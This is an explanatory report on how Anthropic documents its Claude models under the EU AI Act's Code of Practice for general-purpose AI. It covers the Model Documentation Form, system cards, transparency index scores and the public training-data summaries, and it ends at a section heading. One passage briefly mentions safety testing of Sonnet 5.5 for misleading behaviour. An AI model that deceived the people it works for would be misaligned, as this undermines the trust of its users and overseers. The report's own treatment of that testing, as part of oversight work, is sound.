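# Anthropic's documentation of Claude models under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

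## What Anthropic committed to in July 2025

In July 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, announced that it would sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to show that they meet part of the European Union's AI Act. By signing, Anthropic committed to keep technical documentation on each Claude model it offers in the EU, to give part of it to companies that build products on Claude, and to give other parts to regulators on request. The terms of the commitment are public, but most of the documentation is confidential, so outsiders can check only a small part of how Anthropic carries it out.

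### The AI Act and the Code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns AI systems, such as chatbots or hiring tools. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models such as Claude, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. As a rough test, guidance from the European Commission, the EU's executive, says a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The duties fall on the model's provider, wherever it is based. The provider is the organisation that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.

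Under the Act, every provider has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page reproduces in their current wording. A provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to downstream providers (companies that build or intend to build the model into their own AI systems), have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties, including safety evaluations and the reporting of serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

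Article 53 is brief, and the Code turns it into specific steps. Thirteen independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its third and last chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

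The European Commission stresses in its questions and answers on the Code that signing it creates no new legal duties. When supervising signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code. A company that doesn't sign has to report its own measures to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and explain why they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

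Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. Under Article 53, only compliance with a harmonised European standard creates a formal presumption of conformity. Signatories may withdraw from the Code at any time, but would then have to prove compliance by other means.

### The announcement and the signature

CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates Anthropic's announcement to 21 July 2025. Anthropic wrote that it "intends to sign" the code, so the announcement alone does not establish that it signed.

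Anthropic's announcement contains little about model documentation. It praised the Code's principles of transparency, safety and accountability, but discussed in detail only the Safety and Security Frameworks, in which companies describe how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Anthropic presented these frameworks as building on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, first published almost two years earlier, and singled out the risk of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also argued that the rules should stay flexible because methods for assessing such risks are still developing. It did not mention the Model Documentation Form, which lists the facts signatories must have on record about each model, or the information they must give downstream providers. Anthropic's commitment on documentation therefore rests on its signature of the whole Code.

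The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, confirmed that Anthropic had signed. MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) reported this the same morning. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) had set 1 August as the date for publishing the names and had asked for a form signed by someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. The duties began to apply on 2 August.

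Anthropic signed all three chapters of the Code, although a company can opt out of a chapter and lose the benefit of the Code for that subject. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists 21 signatories of the full Code, including Anthropic, and shows that xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. xAI must therefore show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta declined to sign.

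### Commitment 1 and its three measures

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) contains one commitment, "Documentation", which has three measures.

Measure 1.1 requires a signatory to have recorded all the information listed in the Form by the time it places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. Under the Commission's interpretation, this includes offering the model through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model), as a download, through a cloud service or within the provider's own product. Internal use can also count if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

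Anthropic must record the information covered by the Form, but it could use another format and still meet the measure. The absence of a completed Form for a given Claude model would therefore not by itself show a breach.

Signatories must also keep the documentation current, including when they update a model, and must retain earlier versions until 10 years after the model went on the market. A regulator who investigates years later should be able to see what the company had on file at launch and what it changed afterwards.

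Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must publish contact details when it places a model on the market, normally on its website, so that the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. This is the only step in Commitment 1 that the public can check. The signatory must give the AI Office the latest version of the information it requests, within the period the AI Office sets. The AI Office can also request information not in the Form if it needs it for its work.

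Downstream providers are entitled to the parts of the documentation intended for them. They can also request more information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their product or to meet their duties under the Act. The signatory must respond within a reasonable time, and within 14 days at the latest except in exceptional circumstances. It may protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, so the two sides may disagree about how complete a response must be.

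Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the documentation for quality and integrity, protect it from unintended changes and keep it as evidence of compliance. Oliver and Bommasani encourage signatories to follow established technical standards but do not name any, and the chapter includes no outside audit of the records.

### Who receives the documentation

Under the Code's "Transparency" chapter, signatories do not have to publish the Form or file it with the EU. They need only consider whether they could disclose some of the information to the public, and a company that considers this and publishes nothing has kept to the Code.

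According to the introduction to the *Model Documentation Form*, downstream providers should receive their part of the basic information without having to ask, and the Commission interprets the Act in the same way. Measure 1.2 also gives them a contact point for requesting it. Neither the Code nor the Act prescribes a channel, so a provider could post the material on a public page or put it behind a customer login, where outsiders would not see it.

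The AI Office, by contrast, gets its part only on request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the task. National competent authorities, the member states' supervisors under the Act, make their requests through the AI Office. They would typically ask in order to check a high-risk AI system that one company has built on another company's model. Article 78 of the Act requires everyone who receives the information this way to keep it confidential.

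Anthropic must have the documentation ready, but it does not have to send it to the AI Office unless asked. The Office may therefore hold no documentation on a particular Claude model even if Anthropic has done nothing wrong.

### What the Form contains

The Form sorts its items into eight groups and marks the intended recipients of each. The table gives the main contents.

| Group | AI Office | National competent authorities | Downstream providers |
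|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Names, release dates, any earlier model it derives from, proof of authenticity | Same | Same, without proof of authenticity |
| Model properties | Architecture, design, types of input and output, maximum input size, parameter count | Same, but a size range in place of the count and no maximum input size | Architecture, types of input and output, maximum input size, size range |
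| Distribution and licences | EU distribution channels, licence, additional assets such as code or data | Channels and licence | Channels open to them, type of licence, additional assets |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable types of AI system | Same | Same, plus technical means, hardware and software for integration |
| Training process | Stages, methods, reasons for key design choices | Same | Nothing |
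| Data | Types, sources, selection, amount, scope, curation, checks for unsuitable material and bias | Same, with a less precise amount | Types, sources and curation |
| Computation for training | Duration in days, number of operations, method of measurement | Duration range, order of magnitude, method of measurement | Nothing |
| Energy | Energy for training, computation for a sample task, methods of measurement | Same | Nothing |

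The level of detail depends on the recipient. For example, the AI Office can obtain a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values it learns in training, and the usual measure of its size) to at least two significant figures. National authorities and downstream providers get only one of eight ranges. The highest is "more than 1 trillion", so they don't learn how far above 1 trillion the largest models are.

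Similarly, the AI Office can learn the exact amount of computation used for training, say 2.4 × 10^25 operations, while a national authority gets only the order of magnitude. Downstream providers get no figure for computation or energy. A company that builds on Claude and wants to estimate the environmental impact of its product is therefore not entitled to Anthropic's energy figures under the Form.

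Downstream providers learn which types of training data the model's provider used, such as text or images, and which broad sources the data came from, including web crawling, public datasets, private datasets from third parties, user data and synthetic data. They also receive a general description of how the provider cleaned and processed the data. Only regulators receive information on how the provider obtained the data, how much it used and how it looked for illegal content or bias.

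Even the full version is fairly short, with recommended lengths that total about 3,000 words and range from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process. Some answers may be missing for legitimate reasons. If a provider cannot estimate its energy use because a supplier of computing power or hardware has withheld critical information, it may enter "N/A" and state what kind of information it lacks.

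The Form has no item for the results of safety tests or other evaluations, although Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include them. A completed Form would therefore overlap only partly with a system card, the public report on a model's training, abilities and safety tests that Anthropic issues at release. Even a long and candid system card could omit many of the Form's items, and an omission from the card does not prove that the information is missing from the confidential documentation.

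### Duties that are easy to confuse with the Form

The public training summary is separate from the Form. Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires every provider, including providers of open-source models, to publish one on the AI Office's template, so Anthropic would have to publish one for Claude even if it had not signed the Code. The Transparency chapter implements only points (a) and (b) of Article 53(1), which cover documentation for regulators and downstream providers. The summary and the Form overlap somewhat in content, and the Form uses the template's definitions for categories of data source.

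Measure 10.1 of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires additional documentation for models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter mainly covers the four duties in Article 55 of the Act: evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and securing the models against theft or attack. The frameworks that Anthropic discussed in its July announcement fall under this chapter. A company could have excellent safety documentation under this chapter and an incomplete Form, or the reverse.

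Anthropic has also signed a second EU code with "transparency" in its name, but that code has no bearing on whether Anthropic has documented how it built Claude. It covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, so that people can recognise what an AI system has produced, under Article 50 of the Act. The European Commission published it on 10 June 2026, almost a year after the general-purpose AI code (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic among the signatories of the section for providers, and The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) covered the company's first steps under it.

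### The timetable

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Any Claude model that first reached the EU market on or after that date needed its documentation at launch. However, the AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would not treat a signatory's failure to carry out every commitment immediately as a breach of the Code or the Act. It would assume good faith and help the company reach full compliance.

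That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties, including with fines. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, so Anthropic still has time to complete documentation for its older Claude models.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to the law firm Cooley. News reports of a "delay to the AI Act" refer to those rules. The Omnibus did not change Article 53 or the dates above, and enforcement for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

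## What Anthropic's own publications revealed in the first year

No completed Form for any Claude model is known to be public. However, outsiders could have answered part of the Form using what Anthropic published between August 2025 and July 2026. They could have described Claude's inputs, acceptable uses and broad sources of training data, but not the size of the models or the amounts of data, computation and energy used to train them.

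### System cards and the Transparency Hub

Anthropic's main publication on each model is its system card. On its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages about its practices, Anthropic (2026) commits to publishing a card or addendum with each new model family. The cards mostly cover testing. The card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), is more than 150 pages long. It has three pages on training and model characteristics and more than 50 on the alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

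The Hub's model report has a short summary of each model, and another page explains how Anthropic carries out its voluntary commitments. Anthropic archives the commitments page every six months, so outsiders can see what has changed.

The Opus 4.5 card's table of contents lists no section on the Code or the Form. Its introduction, in which Anthropic explains how it trained the model and why it released it, mentions neither. The Hub's commitments page, last updated on 23 July 2026, links Anthropic's practices to the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit and several other pledges, but not to the EU Code.

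The most relevant passage on the page is about the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025. Anthropic calls it its "compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". SB 53 is California's law on frontier AI. The framework deals with severe risks such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, so it relates to the Code's safety chapter and not to the Form. In any case, the Transparency chapter does not require signatories to mention the Code in their publications.

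### Claude Opus 4.5, item by item

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, almost four months after the duties began to apply, so the company needed to have the Form's information on record that day. The table compares the Form's main items with the system card's introduction and the Hub's general statements about Claude.

| Item in the Form | Answered in public? | What Anthropic published |
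|---|---|---|
| Name and release date | Answered | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 |
| Earlier model it derives from | Not answered | A remark that its setup resembles that of earlier Claude models |
| Architecture | Not answered | "Hybrid reasoning model", which describes its two modes of use and not its structure |
| Inputs and outputs | Partly answered | Text and images in, text out, but no maximum input size |
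| Parameter count | Not answered | No figure or range |
| Distribution | Partly answered | Anthropic's API and three cloud services, listed for Claude in general and not for the EU |
| Acceptable use | Answered | A link to the Usage Policy |
| Intended uses and suitable AI systems | Partly answered | Strengths in coding and autonomous tasks, but no list of suitable systems |
| Training process | Partly answered | Pretraining, then further training with human and AI feedback, with little on the reasons for design choices |
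| Data sources | Partly answered | Broad categories, with no named datasets or suppliers |
| Data cleaning | Partly answered | "Deduplication and classification", given as examples |
| Amount of data | Not answered | No figure |
| Computation for training | Not answered | No figure |
| Energy | Not answered | No figure |

The card's description of data sources comes fairly close to what downstream providers are entitled to receive. Anthropic lists public material from the internet, with a cutoff of May 2025, as well as private data obtained from other organisations, work by labelling services and paid contractors, data from users who agreed to its use, and data generated within the company. The card does not separate existing public datasets from pages that Anthropic crawled itself, or specify whether the internally generated data is synthetic.

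Regulators can ask for more, including how Anthropic obtained and checked the data. The card includes some of this information. Anthropic's web crawler follows robots.txt, the file where website owners state whether crawlers may copy their pages, and avoids pages that require a password. On the Hub, Anthropic says it filters "some of our datasets" for child sexual abuse material, but doesn't identify the datasets or the models trained on them. The card also reports tests for political and social bias in the model's answers, but the Form covers how the provider looked for bias in the data.

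The card's changelog records a correction about the training data. Anthropic had said that the only ARC-AGI-1 reasoning puzzles it trained the model on were those in the public training set, but it had actually used a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. The scores it reported were for a separate set of puzzles that it had not used in training. In December 2025 Anthropic also added a paragraph explaining that it still does not train on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Outsiders can see such changes to the card, but not any updates to the confidential documentation.

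### Later models

The next card in the Opus series, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, was published in February and covers no more of these items. Its training data section repeats the Opus 4.5 text almost word for word, including the May 2025 cutoff.

The summaries for the autumn 2026 models are similar. In the Hub's model report of 2 October, Anthropic (2026) gives the release month, types of input and output, and broad data sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5. It does not give their parameter counts or the amounts of data, computation or energy used. The summaries are condensed from longer system cards, which may contain more.

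The wording on data has moved slightly closer to the Form's categories, as it now names synthetic data explicitly and distinguishes public datasets from private ones. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic lists online sources, user data, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models". However, the summary leaves out the cutoff date and the paid contractors that appeared in the Opus 4.5 card. There is no evidence that the Code prompted the new wording.

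Anthropic is much more exact about its safety tests. For example, it reports running about 4,100 simulated sessions to check Sonnet 5.5 for misleading behaviour.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an outside assessment of how much AI companies disclose. ("Foundation model" means much the same as "general-purpose AI model".) Its third edition, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out on 9 December 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

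The Index scores each company on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, such as data and computation; 30 concern the model and its release; and 36 concern its use. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. They resolved their disagreements by discussion and then invited the companies to respond.

For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Anthropic submitted its own report for the 2024 edition but not for the 2025 one, so the team gathered Anthropic's public statements itself. The team also used an AI agent built on Claude 4 and reviewed the agent's findings by hand. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* contains all 100 scores, the assessors' reasons, and comments from Anthropic.

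Anthropic came fourth with 46 points, behind IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66) and above the average of 41. Wan and colleagues give Anthropic's score as 43 in one passage and 46 in another, but the individual scores add up to 46. Anthropic earned 3 of the 34 points for resources, 17 of 30 for the model and 26 of 36 for its use. Its total was five points lower than in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable because 55 of the indicators were new.

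The low score for resources matters most for a comparison with the Form:

- **Data:** Anthropic earned a point for naming its methods of acquiring data, but none for the amount of data, which it called proprietary. It also earned none for its cleaning methods. The assessors found "cleaning" and "filtering" too broad, and the word "including" left open whether the list was complete. The Opus 4.5 card has the same weaknesses.
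- **Computation:** Anthropic scored zero on all nine indicators in this group, which also covers energy. One significant figure would have earned the point for training computation. Anthropic has named Google and Amazon as computing partners, but the assessors could not tell which of them supplied the computing power for Claude Opus 4.
- **Energy:** A company that could not estimate its energy use could still earn the point by explaining what information it lacked and why, much as the Form allows. Anthropic called the information proprietary instead.
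- **Model size:** Anthropic scored zero for basic model properties because it disclosed the types of input and output but not the size, components or architecture. It objected that the indicator should be split up so that partial disclosure would count.
- **Earlier models:** Anthropic earned this point by stating that Claude models do not derive from "other frontier models". That leaves open whether one Claude model derives from another, which the Form also covers.

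Anthropic did far better on information for users and downstream providers. It earned all five points for its acceptable use policy and all five for measures that protect products built on Claude from misuse, as well as points for disclosing its distribution channels and terms of use. Many of the points it lost here were for commercial information that the Form does not request, such as its largest business customers and how many people use its products. The total of 46 is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the Form Anthropic has answered in public.

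Some other signatories of the Code disclosed much more. IBM earned all 34 points for resources, and both IBM and Writer published their training computation and energy use, so signing the Code does not prevent a company from releasing these figures. But IBM and Writer each reported spending about $10 million or less to build their models, so they may have had less to protect than a company competing to build the most capable models. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computation.

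The Index does not measure compliance with the Code. It scored Claude 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, before the duties applied. Signatories, including xAI, averaged 11.2 points more than other companies, but Wan and colleagues believe the Code had not yet affected how much companies disclosed. Mistral, which also signed the full Code, earned no points for resources. The Index's website lists no later edition, so Opus 4.5 and its successors have no comparable score.

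Rishi Bommasani, one of the Index's leaders, was also vice-chair of the group that wrote the Code's Transparency chapter. Wan and colleagues disclose in a footnote that he was an author of the Code, and name no other member of their team as one. The Index is therefore not a fully independent check on the chapter's approach to transparency. The overlap probably had little effect on Anthropic's low scores for data and computation, since most of them rest on Anthropic's own statement that the information is proprietary.

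### Whether missing information points to a breach

None of these gaps shows that Anthropic broke its commitment. Signatories are only "encouraged to consider whether the documented information can be disclosed", according to the line of the Code that Wan and colleagues quote.

Anthropic's replies to the Index are consistent with documentation that is complete but unpublished. Anthropic calls its training computation proprietary, so it presumably knows the figure. But this does not show that Anthropic has recorded the figure in the detail the Form requires, or did so before the model's launch. A more informative system card would not prove that the confidential documentation was complete either.

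The same problem arises with the information owed to downstream providers, who are entitled to know which size range a model falls into. The range for Opus 4.5 appears in neither the card's introduction nor the Hub's general pages. Anthropic may give it to customers privately or not at all, and the public cannot tell which, though a company that builds on Claude could. By contrast, failing to publish the public training summary would itself be a breach once the deadline for that model had passed.

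## The public training summaries for Claude, from late 2025 to late 2026

The public training summary is the only standardised EU document about Claude that outsiders can read. The duty to publish one took effect in August 2025, but for months researchers could not find a summary from any leading AI company, including Anthropic. By early December 2026 they had found nine for Claude models, all released since April 2026, and none for six earlier models.

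### Early criticism

In December 2025 Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future accused OpenAI, Google and Mistral of ignoring the duty. The title of their article, *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), refers to GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models. The article quotes in full the short paragraph each company had written about its training data. It does not mention Anthropic, although Anthropic had released four models since the duty began and had described the data for Claude Opus 4.5 in much the same way.

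In March 2026, the researchers Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz repeated the criticism in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article on the website Tech Policy Press. They named OpenAI, Google and xAI as having failed to publish summaries, and mentioned Claude only as an example of a leading model. Their conference paper, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), covers the five summaries they could find by 12 January 2026, mostly for small or open-source models. They found none from Anthropic, so its omission from the article's list of companies does not mean that it was doing better than those named.

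### What the template requires

The AI Office published its six-page template on 24 July 2025. In the first of three parts, a provider identifies itself and the model, and ticks a size range for each type of training data. The ranges for text are under 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. Open Future, which had proposed exact figures, complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the AI Office had settled for broad ranges.

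In the second part, the provider describes its data sources using the same categories as the Form. The third part covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content.

According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the template, a provider must list the top 10% of the domains it scraped, or fewer if it is a small or medium-sized company. A newspaper or an artist could then look for their own site in the list. A general description is enough for private datasets that are not publicly known.

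The provider must publish the summary by the day it places the model on the market. It must put the summary in a clearly visible place on its website and alongside the model wherever the provider offers it. If the provider trains the model on more data, it may have to update the summary, normally every six months.

### Which Claude models have a summary

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, keeps the largest public record of the summaries. In early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* page covered 80 summaries and listed 46 models that apparently had no summary but, in the Lab's view, should have had one. The table combines the Lab's findings with the models' release dates. The date for Opus 4.7 comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

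| Claude model | Released | Has the Lab found a summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | No |
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No |
| Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | No |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | No |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | No |
| Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | No |
| Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to selected companies | Yes, by 21 August 2026 |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | Yes, by 21 August 2026 |
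| Opus 4.8 | Spring or summer 2026 | Yes, by 21 August 2026 |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (one summary) | By July 2026 | Yes, by 21 August 2026 |
| Sonnet 5 | By August 2026 | Yes, by 21 August 2026 |
| Opus 5 | 23 July 2026 | Yes, by 4 August 2026 |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (one summary) | By early October 2026 | Yes, by early December 2026 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Yes, by early December 2026 |
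| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | Not in any of the Lab's lists |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | Yes, by early December 2026 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Not in any of the Lab's lists |

The Lab does not list Sonnet 5.5 or Fable 5.2 as either found or missing. It may not have checked them yet, so their absence is not evidence that Anthropic failed to publish their summaries. The August dates come from an earlier version of the Lab's list, *Discovered Public Summaries*, and show only that a summary was available by then.

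The first Claude summaries probably appeared in late July or at the start of August 2026. Kieran Maynard, who keeps a separate dataset, had found none by mid-July and called Anthropic's absence conspicuous in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*. *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* reports that Maynard searched again, provider by provider, on 23 July and found six more summaries, none from Anthropic. The Lab evaluated the Opus 5 summary on 4 August, and by 7 August it had seen separate summaries for several Claude models.

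This evidence is not conclusive, because a search can miss a document that is hard to find. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the Lab reported that it could only stumble upon the pages where Anthropic, Google and Mistral keep their summaries. A summary's date can also be misleading. OpenAI labelled its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) version 1 and dated it 29 July, but Maynard's dataset already included a GPT-5.5 summary by 23 July.

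If Anthropic published its first summaries in late July, those for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 were about three months late. The Opus 5 summary is dated the day Anthropic placed the model on the market, so it was on time if Anthropic posted it that day. The Lab records an update one day later. Many other companies also published their summaries shortly before enforcement began on 2 August.

### The summary for Claude Opus 5

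Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026) is eight pages long and names Anthropic's Irish company as the provider. In it, Anthropic confirms that it has signed the Code. It also marks "model dependencies" as not applicable, which implies that Opus 5 is not a modified version of another model. There was no public answer to that question for Opus 4.5.

Anthropic reports that it trained Opus 5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than 1 billion images. This is a small advance on its disclosure for Opus 4.5, which gave no amounts. The top range has no upper limit, and Maynard found that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, falls into the same range for text as the largest models from Google and OpenAI.

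Anthropic marks audio and video as not applicable, but it lists speech-to-text models among those that produced its synthetic data, which suggests that some of the text began as recorded speech. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticks both audio and video and explains that transcripts represent part of this material. Companies with similar data could therefore give different answers.

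Anthropic names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Common Crawl releases new versions regularly and Anthropic does not specify which it used, so website owners cannot look up whether their pages were included. Anthropic says it also used specialised datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, sites where developers share code and data. It reports licensing text and images from rightsholders and obtaining other private datasets, which it describes only as "covering diverse domains and content types".

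Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, collected material from March 2024 to July 2026. According to Anthropic, it respects robots.txt files "where appropriate", as well as paywalls and CAPTCHAs. Where the template calls for the most relevant domain names, Anthropic gives kinds of site:

- technical documentation
- open-source software
- reference sites that consist mostly of text
- document-sharing sites
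- mathematics sites

It adds that the addresses include .com, .org and .net. A publisher cannot learn from this whether ClaudeBot copied its site. The Lab gives the example of Reddit, which sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments. Readers cannot use the summary to check that allegation.

The user data consists of chats and coding sessions that people sent as feedback or allowed Anthropic to use. Anthropic may also use data from its employees' work with internal versions of its models. Anthropic gives the types of model that produced its synthetic data but doesn't name them, although the template requests the names of any that are on the market. OpenAI, by contrast, names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Anthropic also discloses that some of its data comes from "acquired physical texts", without giving their number or kind. Its shorter descriptions of the data for Opus 4.5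 and the autumn 2026 models don't mention this source.

### The Lab's grades

The Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. On their *Methodology* page, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz explain that they split the template into 242 questions, such as whether a provider names its crawler or gives a specific contact. They weight each question from 1 to 25 by importance and convert the total into a percentage of the maximum. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines accessibility and comprehension, or how easily people can find, understand and act on a summary.

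In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Lab gave Anthropic's summary a C for transparency (56.45%, "marginal") and a D+ for usefulness (48.92%, "inadequate").

The strongest part was data processing, with 90% for transparency. The Lab also found that Anthropic describes its crawler well enough. The parts on private datasets (35%) and public datasets (36%) scored lowest for transparency. The part on crawled data scored lowest for usefulness, at 24%, and the Lab criticised the lack of detail about what ClaudeBot had collected.

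The overall transparency score may overstate how transparent the summary is. The Opus 5 summary scored 100% for consistency and 84% for correctness, but only 40% for completeness. Because outsiders can rarely check an answer, the researchers assume it is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it.

The weights are also a matter of judgement, as the researchers acknowledge. Gahntz leads AI policy work at the Mozilla Foundation, Mozilla supported the research, and all three researchers have argued publicly for stricter enforcement. Small differences between grades therefore mean little. Gaps in the summaries are easier to verify, because anyone can open the Opus 5 summary and see that it has no list of websites.

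| Provider and models | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias: Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative: Apertus | A | A+ |
| Hugging Face: SmolLM3 | B+ | B+ |
| Nvidia: Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Amazon: Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI: all six graded summaries | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic: Haiku 5.5 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic: the other seven graded summaries | C | D+ |
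| Meta: all three graded summaries | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek: V4 | D+ | D+ |

Anthropic's grades are typical of large commercial developers, and slightly below those of OpenAI and Google. The small developers with the highest grades often had an easier task. The Swiss AI Initiative, for example, used only public datasets for Apertus and ran no crawler of its own, so it had fewer sources to describe and no licensing deals to protect. Nvidia and Amazon are better comparisons for Anthropic, and both received somewhat higher grades.

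The Lab credits Anthropic and Mistral with publishing separate summaries for models in the same family, which often show important differences between them. Google covers a whole family with one document, and OpenAI states that its GPT-6 Astra summary also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Anthropic names its crawler, so website owners know which one to block. In August 2026 the Lab found that Mistral and some others had not named theirs.

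A company's general openness does not reliably predict whether it has published these summaries. The Lab has found no summary from IBM or Writer, the leaders of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. It lists four IBM models and two Writer models as missing a summary.

### Possible defences

The Lab's pages include no reply from Anthropic. According to the Lab, Euractiv quoted providers and the AI Office in an article of 7 August 2026, *AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures*. Anthropic could make the arguments below, but there is no sign that it has made them about its summaries.

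The Commission says it took trade secrets into account when it decided how much detail to require for each kind of source. Anthropic might still say that a list of its most-crawled websites is a trade secret, and it has already called the amount of its training data proprietary. Warso and Keller doubt that there is much to protect, because they believe all the major developers train on nearly the same public web data and so would have almost identical lists. That is plausible but untested, since as of 7 August 2026 the Lab had found no provider that named the specific sites it crawled.

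A better defence is that a company could read the template's heading for the field, "Summary of the most relevant domain names crawled", as permission to describe the sites in general terms. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported that the scope of the 10% requirement was unclear when the template came out. But the Commission's questions and answers refer to a list of domains, and lawyers at Pinsent Masons also concluded that companies must publish a list of the websites they used most. On that reading, Anthropic's answer for Opus 5 and those of its main competitors are incomplete.

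The main question about the six models without a summary is whether they were legally new. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further work on a model after the main pretraining run as part of the same model's life cycle. A new version of a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 might therefore not need a summary until August 2027. The guidelines are not binding, and the law firm Clifford Chance wrote in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) that they leave important questions open.

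This argument fits Opus 4.1 best. Anthropic released it three days after the duty began and a few months after Claude Opus 4. If it is Opus 4 with further training, Anthropic may still have until 2027 to comply. Outsiders cannot tell how much of Opus 4's training it shares. The Lab's pages for *Claude Opus 4.1* and *Claude Opus 4.5* list both as new models.

The argument is harder to extend to the other five because Anthropic later published separate summaries for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. It would not have needed to do this before 2027 if it regarded them as versions of a model from before August 2025. It may have done so out of caution, or because it started a new pretraining run for Opus 4.7.

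The Commission also lets several models share one summary if the content would be identical and the provider names each of them. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 might qualify, since Anthropic described their training data in almost the same words. But Anthropic would still have to publish a summary that names both, and the Lab has found none.

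## Enforcement since August 2026 and access to the confidential documentation

Anyone can check a public training summary for gaps, but the model documentation is much harder to check because only the AI Office and downstream providers are entitled to request it. By early December 2026, no request specifically for Anthropic's model documentation was publicly known, nor was any complaint or official finding about it. This is weak evidence that nobody has checked it, because requests, answers and complaints normally stay confidential.

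### The AI Office's route

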